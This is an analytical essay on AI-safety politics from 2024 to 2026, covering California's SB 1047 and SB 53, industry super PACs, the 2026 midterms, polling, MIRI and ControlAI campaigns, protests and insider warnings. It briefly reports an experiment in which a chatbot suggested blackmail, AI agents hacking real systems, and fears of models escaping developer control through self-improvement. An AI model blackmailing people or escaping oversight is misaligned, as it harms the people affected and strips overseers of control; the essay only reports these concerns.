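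The bill would have required developers to test whether their models could cause "critical harm", meaning mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from events such as a cyberattack or the use of a biological weapon. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), companies would also have had to be able to turn off any model they controlled and to send their safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable for harm or imminent threats to public safety. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi, who supported the bill, wrote that its safeguards mostly amounted to having a safety policy, disclosing it and following it.

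Supporters talked about catastrophe throughout. One co-sponsor was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the 2023 extinction statement. *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, a release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, quotes another co-sponsor, Encode Justice, warning that AI could disrupt the financial system, shut down the power grid or create biological weapons. But none of the statements in the release mentions extinction, an omission Nate Soares had complained about while the bill was being drafted. SB 1047 therefore tested a campaign about catastrophe, run partly by people known for warning about extinction, rather than the extinction message itself.

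OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. Opponents argued that it would make developers responsible for what others did with their models, discourage companies from sharing models openly and drive start-ups out of California. OpenAI wanted Congress to set such rules instead. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from Silicon Valley, objected that the bill focused on hypothetical existential risks and largely ignored present harms such as misinformation and discrimination. Within the industry, however, Elon Musk supported the bill, and after Wiener amended it, Anthropic wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

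Poll results depended on who wrote the question. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that campaigns for regulation, told Californians that the bill would require safety tests and make developers liable for catastrophic harm if they had not taken precautions. In its three polls that July and August, between 59% and 70% supported the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, told respondents that small start-ups might pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for disobeying "state bureaucrats", and that companies might leave the state. The bill would not have covered a start-up too small to spend millions on a model. In the Chamber's poll, 28% supported the bill and 46% opposed it. Support varied by as much as 42 points depending on the description, so few voters can have had a settled opinion.

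### Why Newsom vetoed it

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he disagreed with anyone who thought there was no problem to solve. He did not call the bill's supporters alarmist.

Newsom's main objection was that the bill selected models by their cost and computing power rather than by the risks they posed. He wrote that a smaller, specialised model might be as dangerous, so the law could give the public a false sense of security. A large model would face strict standards even when people used it for the most basic tasks. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do and how they are developing. He also said he had signed more than a dozen bills in the previous 30 days on "specific, known risks" from AI.

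Wiener replied that Newsom was criticizing the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, and that the governor's office had not raised these points while the bill could still be changed. A third co-sponsor, Economic Security California Action, blamed the veto on the power of a rich industry. Newsom had opened his veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, which gave him a reason to listen to them.

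Twelve days before the veto, Newsom had also told a technology conference that the bill could have a chilling effect on the industry. He asked which of AI's risks were demonstrable and which were hypothetical, and said he couldn't solve for everything. So the danger's remoteness probably counted against the bill. Newsom accepted the warning in principle, so this isn't quite the harm that critics of public warnings predict. He gave the warning less weight than the industry's objections and the harms he could already point to.

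### How SB 53 passed a year later

Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Test for critical harms and take reasonable care to prevent them | Publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it |
| Turning models off | Developers must be able to do it | No requirement |
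| Outside audits | Every year | None |
| Penalties | The attorney general could sue over a catastrophe | Fines of up to $1 million for breaking the transparency rules |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected |
| Danger defined in the text | Mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage |

The two bills differed most in what they required. SB 53 required the largest developers to disclose what they were doing about catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents to the state, which several had already promised to do in some form. It didn't make them liable for a catastrophe.

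The coalition behind SB 53 was also different. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. One of its leaders was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed that bill. The group recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. Wiener wrote these into SB 53, so Newsom could say that it rested on the evidence he had asked for. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before he signed it, while several technology trade groups still opposed it.

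Wiener and his allies now spoke more about transparency and trust, but the text of SB 53 is no less alarming than that of SB 1047. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model escaping its developer's control, which is close to what people who warn about extinction fear. If talk of catastrophe had been the main obstacle in 2024, SB 53 should have met the same resistance. It met less, most likely because it would cost companies less. The comparison is imperfect, since AI had advanced in the meantime and the experts had made it politically safer for Newsom to sign. But Wiener, Newsom and California were common to both bills, so the comparison is better than most available on this question.

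### The White House and the fight over state laws

Two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was responding to an essay in which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark admitted that he was afraid of what AI might become. Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* reports that Dario Amodei replied by stressing Anthropic's commitment to "American AI leadership" and its agreement with the Trump administration on key policies. Such accusations may therefore make companies more careful about what they say.

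However, Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a "frenzy" of state regulation, so he was objecting to laws as well as to fear. As a venture capitalist, he had business interests in AI. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) reports that executives at his firm are among the directors of the political group Innovation Council Action.

Republicans had started trying to override state AI laws well before Clark's essay. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. In the Senate, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee agreed a compromise with the ban's main supporter, Ted Cruz, but then abandoned it. According to Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*, the proposal had failed less than 24 hours later. Supporters tried again that autumn, through the annual defence bill, and failed. In December President Trump signed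 an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In the same week, Transformer reported, New York's governor cut back the RAISE Act, a bill on catastrophic risk that resembled SB 1047, and made it more like SB 53.

The proposed ban would have blocked many state rules on discrimination, deepfakes and chatbots, as well as laws inspired by fear of catastrophe. In his order, Trump criticised only one state law by name, Colorado's, which deals with discrimination by AI systems in areas such as hiring and lending.

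### Leading the Future and its rivals

A super PAC is a committee that can raise and spend unlimited money on American elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. The largest in AI politics, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025. It wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are also among its biggest donors. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, describes its aims as blocking state rules and punishing the legislators who push for them.

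Its main rival, Public First, launched a few months later to campaign for stronger safeguards. Amodei gave it $1 million, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). In early 2026 Anthropic also gave $20 million to a non-profit linked to it, Public First Action (Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems’ AI problem*). Sledge notes that Anthropic doesn't allow its gifts to the non-profit to be spent on elections. Each network has one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans.

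The biggest fight between Leading the Future and Public First was over Alex Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act and ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in New York in June 2026. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher. The result is hard to call a victory for either network, because Leading the Future helped defeat a man who co-wrote a law it disliked, but Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety.

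Nationally, groups that wanted stricter rules spent more on federal candidates than the industry's side did. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) counts $44.4 million from super PACs that favour safety rules or attack the power of AI companies, and $27.9 million from those that favour light regulation. These figures leave out lobbying and general advertising. Meta alone spent $5.8 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2025, nearly six times as much as Anthropic. Build American AI, a group allied with the industry, spent at least half a million dollars on advertisements to build a list of more than 500,000 supporters, according to Transformer. Leicht had worried that opponents would dismiss public support for AI safety as manufactured, but critics could say the same of the industry's support.

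Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) estimates that AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups before the midterms. That total includes Anthropic's money, so it covers both sides of the industry's dispute over AI rules and overstates how much was given to oppose them.

### The midterm elections of November 2026

Democrats won both houses of Congress. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a client briefing from the law firm WilmerHale, gives them 256 House seats to the Republicans' 169 and 55 Senate seats to 44. It describes AI as a newly prominent issue. Candidates from both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills that voters associated with data centres, and children's use of chatbots.

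The industry's money achieved little. Leading the Future entered three competitive general election races and lost all of them, according to Gage. In the largest, its affiliates spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline". Sledge calculates that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending up to late October went to contested general election races, which suggests the PACs knew how unpopular AI had become. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

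The Democrats Public First supported won, including Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and is going to Congress, while most of the Republicans it supported lost. But Democrats won almost everywhere that year, so it is impossible to tell how much Public First's support affected either group's results.

The results also don't show that voters rewarded warnings about extinction. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI decided few votes outside local races and ballot measures. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* gives anxiety about AI and technology more credit for the Democrats' victories. Where AI was clearly on the ballot, the question was usually about data centres, which voters opposed in 40 of 41 local measures. *The AI Election* (2026), by Tech Oversight, a group that campaigns against the power of technology companies,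 found Democratic advertisements about technology in 136 federal and governors' races. Most linked the industry to the cost of living or corruption, though some warned about AI's dangers.

The midterm results may affect safety policy most by making legislators less afraid of the AI industry's money. Molly White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, writes that much of the cryptocurrency industry's influence in Congress comes from politicians' fear of its super PACs. The same was probably true of AI. Hashim expects members of Congress to worry less about the AI industry's money. He also expects a law early in 2027 that requires testing and approval of the most powerful models. Rijo (2026), in *Democrats win Congress*, argues that the results have upended Republican plans to override state AI laws. Any new federal law would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override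 his veto.

### How far apart the parties are

By October 2025, party leaders differed on AI. The Berkman Klein Center's *How AI Could Drive 2026 Midterm Elections* (2025) quotes two researchers who said Republicans were casting doubt on any regulation of the industry, while Democrats emphasised consumer protection and resisted concentrated corporate power. If voters follow their party's leaders, as they did on climate change, the gap between Republican and Democratic voters should grow.

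It was still small the following summer. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. The institute asked about federal oversight in eight ways, and support ranged from 59% to 78%. The report breaks down the answers by party for five of the eight.

| Oversight option | All in favour | All against | Democrats | Republicans |
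|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards rather than no regulation | 78% | 8% | 82% | 77% |
| Mandatory safety testing before release | 71% | 13% | 72% | 72% |
| A focus on safety review rather than on AI's opportunities | 69% | 19% | – | – |
| Formal review, as for new drugs, rather than a light touch | 68% | 20% | – | – |
| Required rather than voluntary review | 65% | 22% | – | – |
| A formal review process before release | 65% | 19% | 64% | 66% |
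| Standards led by government rather than by companies | 62% | 24% | 67% | 61% |
| Federal testing for national security | 59% | 23% | 56% | 65% |

Republicans were more supportive than Democrats of two of the five. The option in the first row mentioned preventing AI from evading human control, and 77% of Republicans chose it, so mentioning loss of control doesn't seem to put most of them off.

The survey is too small to detect modest differences between the parties. It included about 339 Republicans. If there were as many Democrats, the margin of error for the 9-point gap on national security testing would be

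1.96 × √((0.65 × 0.35 + 0.56 × 0.44) / 339) ≈ 0.073, or 7.3 points.

This assumes a simple random sample. The institute had to weight the answers, so its margin for the whole survey is 4.2 points, compared with 3.1 for a simple random sample of that size. Widening the party margin in the same proportion gives about 10 points, so every gap in the table could be due to chance. The largest party gap in the survey, 11 points on export controls, is just outside the margin, and Republicans were the stricter party on that question.

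The institute campaigns for regulation and wrote all eight questions, and the Chamber of Commerce's poll on SB 1047 showed how low support can fall when a question is worded unfavourably. The institute did, however, generally present each option in its forced-choice questions with the strongest objection to it. It found that only 16% of voters, and 20% of Republicans, would bar states from regulating AI, which is also a warning to Republican leaders.

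A different question produced a wider gap. *New Poll* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, another group that campaigns for regulation, reports a February survey that asked 1,004 likely voters to choose between keeping humans in charge and developing AI quickly with few rules. Among people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024, 89% chose human control, compared with 73% of Trump voters. The "human control" option also included preventing concentrated power and holding companies accountable, which may have appealed more to Democrats.

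Neither survey can show whether the gap has grown since. Both took place before President Trump's remarks on AI in September 2026 and before the midterms, in which Democrats campaigned partly on opposition to technology companies. Most of the Republicans Public First supported lost, so fewer of them will be in the new Congress to show Republican voters that AI safety is their issue too. Irwin and colleagues expect Democrats to split over AI, which could keep the issue from dividing neatly by party.

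### Whether the rhetoric provoked the opposition

The industry's counter-campaign should have followed the loudest warnings if alarm provoked it, and should have followed the bills, even those unrelated to extinction, if binding rules provoked it.

The timing fits the second explanation better. The best-known warnings came out in the spring of 2023. Critics attacked them at once, but the industry didn't set up a super PAC for more than two years. In 2023 AI companies said they were worried about safety and favoured regulation. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* describes how they later changed course. The super PAC, Leading the Future, launched about eight weeks after the Senate refused to ban state AI laws, when bills on powerful models were advancing in California and New York.

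Colorado's law is the most useful case for telling the explanations apart, because it is about discrimination and its supporters didn't campaign on human extinction. Companies lobbied hard against it anyway, the state delayed it, and the White House singled it out.

The cryptocurrency industry has also spent heavily on politics, though nobody has warned that cryptocurrency will cause human extinction. White counts $170 million of spending by its super PACs in the 2026 midterms, about six times what Gage attributes to the AI industry's side. Sledge and Campaign Legal Center both say the AI industry is copying the cryptocurrency industry's methods, and Campaign Legal Center traces similar spending back to oil and drug companies. There is no sign that extinction warnings made AI companies spend more than a threatened industry usually does.

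The industry seems to organise against rules that would be expensive for the largest developers or their investors, rather than against every binding rule. Newsom signed more than a dozen AI bills in the month he vetoed SB 1047, and the industry mounted no comparable campaign against them.

Rhetoric did affect what the opponents said and probably whom they persuaded. Sacks could accuse Anthropic of spreading fear because Clark had just written about his own fear. Lofgren and Newsom both contrasted hypothetical dangers with harms that were already happening, and an industry that wants to stop a bill in California needs Democrats like them. A campaign that opened with real failures of control might have made that contrast harder to draw, although there were fewer such failures to cite in 2024.

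The warnings also contributed to the opposition indirectly, because people who feared catastrophe helped write SB 1047, and without them there might have been no bill for the industry to fight. But the industry was reacting to a proposed law, and gentler language would probably not have prevented much of its opposition. Wiener reduced that opposition in 2025 mainly by proposing a less demanding bill.

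## The campaigns of 2024 to 2026 against superintelligence

While California debated safety tests, MIRI and ControlAI, a newer British group, decided to call for a much stronger measure, a government ban on developing superintelligence. They also planned to tell the public that superintelligence could kill everyone.

### Why they stopped addressing only experts

MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced the change in January 2024 in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. He explained that MIRI had lost hope in research and become slightly more hopeful about politics. Soares had already admitted that the research programme MIRI began in 2017 had "largely failed", and GPT-4 was more capable than some of the staff had expected. But the public had responded to the 2023 warnings better than MIRI had feared. Yudkowsky's article was the most visited page on TIME's website for a week, and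 the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened a forum by asking his guests how likely they thought doom was.

Bourgon still thought policy work was very unlikely to save humanity. He preferred it because every other plan he knew of looked worse, so people who still have hope in research have little reason to follow him. One colleague dissented in a note to the update, saying that MIRI was better at research than at campaigning. This colleague thought technical arguments aimed at government scientists and company decision-makers would achieve more in the next few years than philosophical ones aimed at the public.

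Legislators remained MIRI's main audience, but in its 2024 communications strategy MIRI reasoned that it also had to reach their advisers and the voters they want to please. It chose blunt language because it expected ordinary bargaining to weaken any law until it was useless, unless legislators understood that superintelligence would kill their children. Staff at more diplomatic groups often agreed with MIRI in private but said something milder in public, so nobody else was making the full case. MIRI accepted that some people would stop inviting it to meetings. In the meantime, it asked governments and companies for an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical means to halt AI development if they ever decided to.

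ControlAI objected to working quietly partly on moral grounds. In *Designing the DIP*, an explanation of its "Direct Institutional Plan", the group accuses insiders of having told each other one thing and the public another for over a decade. One of its examples is "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", an influential paper co-written by Dario Amodei, which discusses accidents without mentioning extinction. ControlAI argues that this silence destroys trust and is also self-defeating, because nobody discusses the danger when the people who know about it keep quiet. It also argues, more practically, that sympathetic insiders have to compete for a few influential jobs, while there is always another legislator to brief.

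ControlAI had itself campaigned on other subjects, including deepfakes. Alfour says it did so to get its funding started. Oliver Habryka, who runs the LessWrong forum, replied that the deepfake campaign had been misleading and guessed that its real purpose was to slow AI down. Alfour denied that it was misleading. The dispute is a small example of the distrust campaigners risk when they lead with a more immediate harm, though Habryka was an insider who already knew what ControlAI feared most.

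### A bestseller

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They argue that the title is literally true of superintelligence built with anything like present methods, and they call for an international halt. According to *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*, the book reached seventh on the New York Times list for combined print and electronic nonfiction and eighth on the hardcover list. That December, MIRI reported that producing and promoting the book had cost far more than the book had earned, though MIRI had never expected a profit. It did not give a sales total. The book's endorsers were unusually varied and included Yoshua Bengio, the economist Ben Bernanke, Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon.

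Reviewers disagreed sharply about the book. In an Asterisk review quoted in a discussion of MIRI's fundraiser, Clara Collier found it more accessible than the authors' earlier work but "significantly less coherent". She objected that their conclusions had not changed since 2008, although AI had. She thought today's most advanced systems might be safer than the ones Yudkowsky first imagined, because developers train them on human writing, which carries human values. A MIRI employee replied that the book's online supplement dealt with this argument at length. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Scott Alexander recalls that when he asked MIRI why he should give it a grant rather than fund better-connected groups, it answered "moral clarity".

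The evidence that the book changed politics is thin. Several members of Congress told MIRI that it had influenced their thinking, but MIRI did not name them, and Soares had heard similar private praise before publication. On 30 April 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders hosted a public livestream on "The Existential Threat of AI" and complained that Congress had never seriously discussed it. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) reports that he cited many experts' warnings, so the book deserves at most part of the credit. *The current bottleneck is political will* counts 40 members of Congress who have publicly discussed AGI or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023, but that rise began long before the book came out.

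### An evening at Harvard

The best measurement of the effect of the book's message comes from a public talk Soares gave at Harvard on 11 March 2026. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then spent 35 minutes answering objections from the Harvard physicist Greg Kestin, and took questions from the audience. Kestin and Soares asked the audience before and after how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment of humanity if companies were largely unimpeded. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both times.

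The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, which makes the effect look larger than it was. People chose one of seven ranges, and the researchers treated each answer as the midpoint of its range. The median therefore rose 20 points when the middle answer moved up one range, from 40–60% to 60–80%. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 gave a higher answer after the talk, 6 gave a lower one, and 54 gave the same one.

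| How much they had heard of the argument before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Alfour's theory that ignorance is the main obstacle predicts this pattern, because newcomers should learn the most. But the newcomers started out about as worried as the people who knew the arguments well, and ended the evening more worried than they were. Some of the newcomers' alarm might therefore wear off as they meet the counterarguments that experienced listeners already know, but nobody surveyed them again.

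The audience members had chosen to attend, and their views were far from typical even before Soares spoke. Their median estimate was already 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. Before the talk, 93% agreed with the 2023 extinction statement, compared with 70% of American voters in a poll that July. The same talk might have little effect on a less receptive audience, or it might change their views more, since they would start out less concerned.

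There was also no control group, which the organisers could have created by giving out seats by lottery and surveying the losers twice on the same evening. As in the Existential Risk Observatory's studies, people could guess what the researchers hoped to find, though here they answered anonymously. People who skipped the second survey are a further problem, because bored or annoyed listeners may have left early. If the 40 people who answered only the first survey had not changed their minds at all, the mean rise would shrink to about

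6.4 × 89 / 129 ≈ 4.4 points.

Soares both gave the talk and co-wrote the study, though *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes most of these weaknesses. The result is decent evidence that a frank talk can worry willing listeners who are new to the subject. Kestin and Soares did not ask whether anyone would write to a senator or vote differently.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

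On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be developed safely and controllably, and strong public support. This went much further than the six-month pause proposed in 2023. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not sign it, though all three had signed the one-sentence extinction statement, which required nothing specific of them.

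The signers of the statement against superintelligence included Bengio and Hinton, the Trump ally Steve Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Prince Harry. *Cheat Sheet*, a handout for volunteers who lobby legislators, puts the total at more than 136,000, over four times as many as signed the pause letter.

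That breadth may keep the cause from becoming partisan, as climate change did when Republican voters came to see it as a Democratic issue. A voter who takes cues from Bannon and one who takes them from Rice would both find someone they trust on the list. Party differences over AI safety were still small in June 2026, but they were also small in 2023, so we can't credit the statement for that. FLI later gathered a similarly mixed group behind a declaration of AI policy priorities such as "Keeping Humans In Charge". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* notes that these allies don't necessarily share the movement's most extreme fears. They may disagree when somebody has to decide what a ban covers.

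The statement has had no visible effect on the law, and no country has adopted the prohibition. A legislature that wanted to adopt it would have to specify in advance which training runs might produce a superintelligence, which the signers did not do.

### Briefing legislators one at a time

ControlAI began contacting British parliamentarians in late 2024, mostly without introductions. Leticia García Martínez, one of its advisers, had briefed more than 70 of them by May 2025. She reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that at least four in five were only somewhat familiar with AI. One staffer told her ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes", and she writes that few parliamentarians had staff with time to study AI.

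She found that if she only asserted that AI could cause extinction, she had to prove it herself. So she showed politicians the 2023 extinction statement and let them read the names of those who had signed it. When a parliamentarian suggested that the chief executives were hyping their products, she pointed to Hinton, who had left Google, and to employees willing to give up valuable shares to speak out. Executives' warnings did not move conservative focus groups in America, but the list of names seems to have worked on British politicians. The extinction statement may therefore have been especially useful in private meetings two years after its publication.

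About a third of the people she met agreed to back ControlAI's campaign. TechRepublic's *UK Politicians Push for Tougher AI Controls* reported in December 2025 that more than 100 parliamentarians had backed it, and by 5 May 2026 there were 125. They include a former minister for AI, Viscount Camrose, and a former defence secretary, Lord Browne. Their statement is milder than MIRI's message and does not ask for a ban. In it, they note that Nobel laureates and AI executives have called extinction risk a global priority, say that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and ask the government to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful systems.

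In *How Effective Is ControlAI's Parliamentary Outreach*, lgonza and a co-author rank the campaign among the fastest in recent British politics. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, which works with ControlAI, a conflict of interest they disclose. The campaign's record looks less favorable in their comparison if one counts only members of the House of Commons, who have most of the power to make law. Of the 125 supporters, 32 sit in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, and the other 93 are split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords.

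| Campaign | MPs who signed | Months | MPs per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI (from 2024) | about 46 | 16 | 2.9 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill (from 2020) | 192 | about 66 | 2.9 |
| People's Pledge, for a referendum on EU membership (from 2011) | 87 | about 12 | 7.3 |
| The Big Ask, for a climate law (from 2005) | 412 | about 42 | 9.8 |

Only about three people at ControlAI worked on this, and most MPs had never heard of the issue, so matching Zero Hour's pace is still a good result. MPs supported the Big Ask by signing a parliamentary motion, which commits them to little. But the Big Ask also led to the Climate Change Act of 2008, after about 200,000 people had written to their MPs.

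Support in Parliament may also be shallow. A critic who replied to Alfour in February 2026 counted 35 MPs among the 112 supporters, and noted that 33 MPs had just signed a motion about chatbots and children. Of the five MPs he looked up from the 35, only one had spoken publicly about superintelligence. Alfour expected support to "snowball", but growth slowed from about eight names a month before February to four or five a month between February and May, possibly because ControlAI was busy turning signatures into action. At the end of July, Fortune (2026) still gave the total as "more than 125".

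Some action followed in Parliament. The House of Lords held two debates in January 2026, one about extinction risk and one about a possible international moratorium. In March Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports the campaign, tabled an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. ControlAI helped draft the amendment, which had 11 co-sponsors from three parties. It would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, much like the off switch that MIRI had asked for two years before. The Commons had not considered it by early May. ControlAI's supporters are mostly backbenchers, while ministers control the government's bills. Between late 2024 and the end of 2025, lgonza and the co-author count at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with the industry and its allies, and about one with ControlAI.

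The campaign is stronger evidence that candour works than that mass persuasion does. ControlAI won supporters in private meetings, as advocates of quiet lobbying recommend, but used the extinction message that many of those advocates thought politicians would reject. Its British mailing list also sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, which it estimates produced between five and ten supporters. That is at least 1,000 emails per supporter, whereas the briefings gained one supporter for roughly every two meetings. But the emails took less of ControlAI's staff time, and they may have made some politicians more willing to accept a meeting.

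### Paying for an audience

ControlAI also pays popular video makers to cover the risk. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel from 2025 and early 2026 had drawn just over 8,000 views in total. One paid collaboration drew 1.6 million, and a sponsored episode of the science programme SciShow drew 1.8 million. FLI has funded 30 projects through a similar scheme and plans to spend $100,000 a month on it.

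These numbers measure reach, and a view can mean anything from close attention to a few distracted seconds. Hank Green, who runs SciShow, has said he leans towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill everyone, so even the presenter was not fully persuaded. The pressure to attract viewers can also distort the message. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, made one about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could resort to blackmail. The video did poorly, so he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in the company's paper, and it reached 10 million views.

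Public awareness of AI as an extinction risk rose over the same period, but so did the amount of news about AI. A sponsor could measure the videos' effect by paying for them in some regions and not in others, then comparing awareness and letters to legislators. A film's audience is easier to interpret because people pay to see it. *The AI Doc*, a documentary about the danger, sold around 80,000 tickets in its first ten days. MIRI, which had urged its readers to help, considered this a good start but well short of a critical mass.

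### Marches and blockades

PauseAI's march in London in February 2026 drew about 300 people, a large turnout for the cause but a tiny fraction of the city's nine million residents. MIRI decided in 2024 not to organise protests because they did not suit its strengths, but by mid-2026 it was advertising one in San Francisco to its readers.

Single data centres have drawn crowds of similar size or larger in much smaller places. In August 2025 hundreds of residents filled public meetings in Tucson, Arizona, about a proposed complex called Project Blue, and the city council then voted unanimously against annexing the site. The residents objected mainly to the project's use of water and electricity. But the developer kept pursuing the project without the city's water, so even this local victory didn't necessarily stop the complex.

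A smaller group, Stop AI, blocked the entrances to OpenAI's offices in San Francisco and planned to use a necessity defence in court, arguing that it broke the law to prevent a greater harm. *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* acknowledges that climate activists have had mixed results with this defence, but expresses hope that a win would let protesters keep blocking AI offices. It also describes the blockades as a way to show worried members of the public that they can act. The experiments on radical flanks suggest that such tactics could win sympathy for moderate groups, provided the public can tell the groups apart.

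### Threats, an attack and the question of blame

In November 2025 OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay inside after a former member of Stop AI allegedly threatened its employees. Stop AI said that he had assaulted another member, and that it had expelled him and warned the police.

After the petrol bomb attack on Sam Altman's home the following April, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, and other industry figures blamed inflammatory language from "doomers". The suspect had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public forum as "Butlerian Jihadist", a reference to a crusade against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels (Transformer). The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that a blog in his name had also discussed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. PauseAI condemned the attack and said that violence against anyone was "antithetical to everything we stand for".

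Lehane had an interest in discrediting his company's critics, but he could still be right. If the accounts belonged to the attacker, he had absorbed the warnings, and believing that a company is about to kill everyone is an obvious motive to stop it. But posts about a book don't prove what drove him. Millions of people have watched interviews with the book's authors and almost none have turned violent, though one more attacker could kill somebody.

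There is no clear sign that the attack reduced public support for safety policy. The AI Policy Institute's poll two months later found large majorities for oversight, but no comparable poll exists from just before the attack. Both cases weaken Transformer's hope that political organising will give angry people a better outlet, since both men had already found an organised group. In the November case, however, other members of the group noticed the danger and called the police.

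## The insider warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which an AI model learns from a huge body of text. In his opening post, he accused both companies of acting irresponsibly and "gambling with our lives" in a race to build a self-improving superintelligence (reproduced in Harici, 2026).

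Coxon's main fear was recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system makes itself more capable without human help. He expected "superhuman systems that can hack anything" before long, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026). He also wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

The post had over 150 million views by 10 September, when Forlini (2026) wrote about it for Fortune. X counts a view each time a post appears on a screen, so the number of people who read it closely will be much lower. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, points out that others had said much the same thing before without attracting as much attention. The timing probably helped, because AI agents had been hacking real systems that summer. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's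 resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) directed its readers to a story about the agents.

### Agreement from inside the industry

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied within a day. He said Coxon was right and that Anthropic had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He put the risk at over 10% within a decade.

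Paul Christiano's statement was more of a surprise, because he had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and developers to make it safe. He co-wrote the 2016 paper that ControlAI later criticised for discussing accidents without mentioning extinction. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", and warned that most people could die. He was joining OpenAI's nonprofit safety team to reduce the danger, whereas Coxon had left the industry because of much the same fear. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a 10% risk of extinction seemed "a not unreasonable estimate".

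Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay in September 2026 on pacing the development of AI. By 16 September his rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk had also called for a slowdown, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). This was a large change for Altman, who had criticised the 2023 letter that asked for a six-month pause. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that industry leaders wanted to give government regulation time to catch up.

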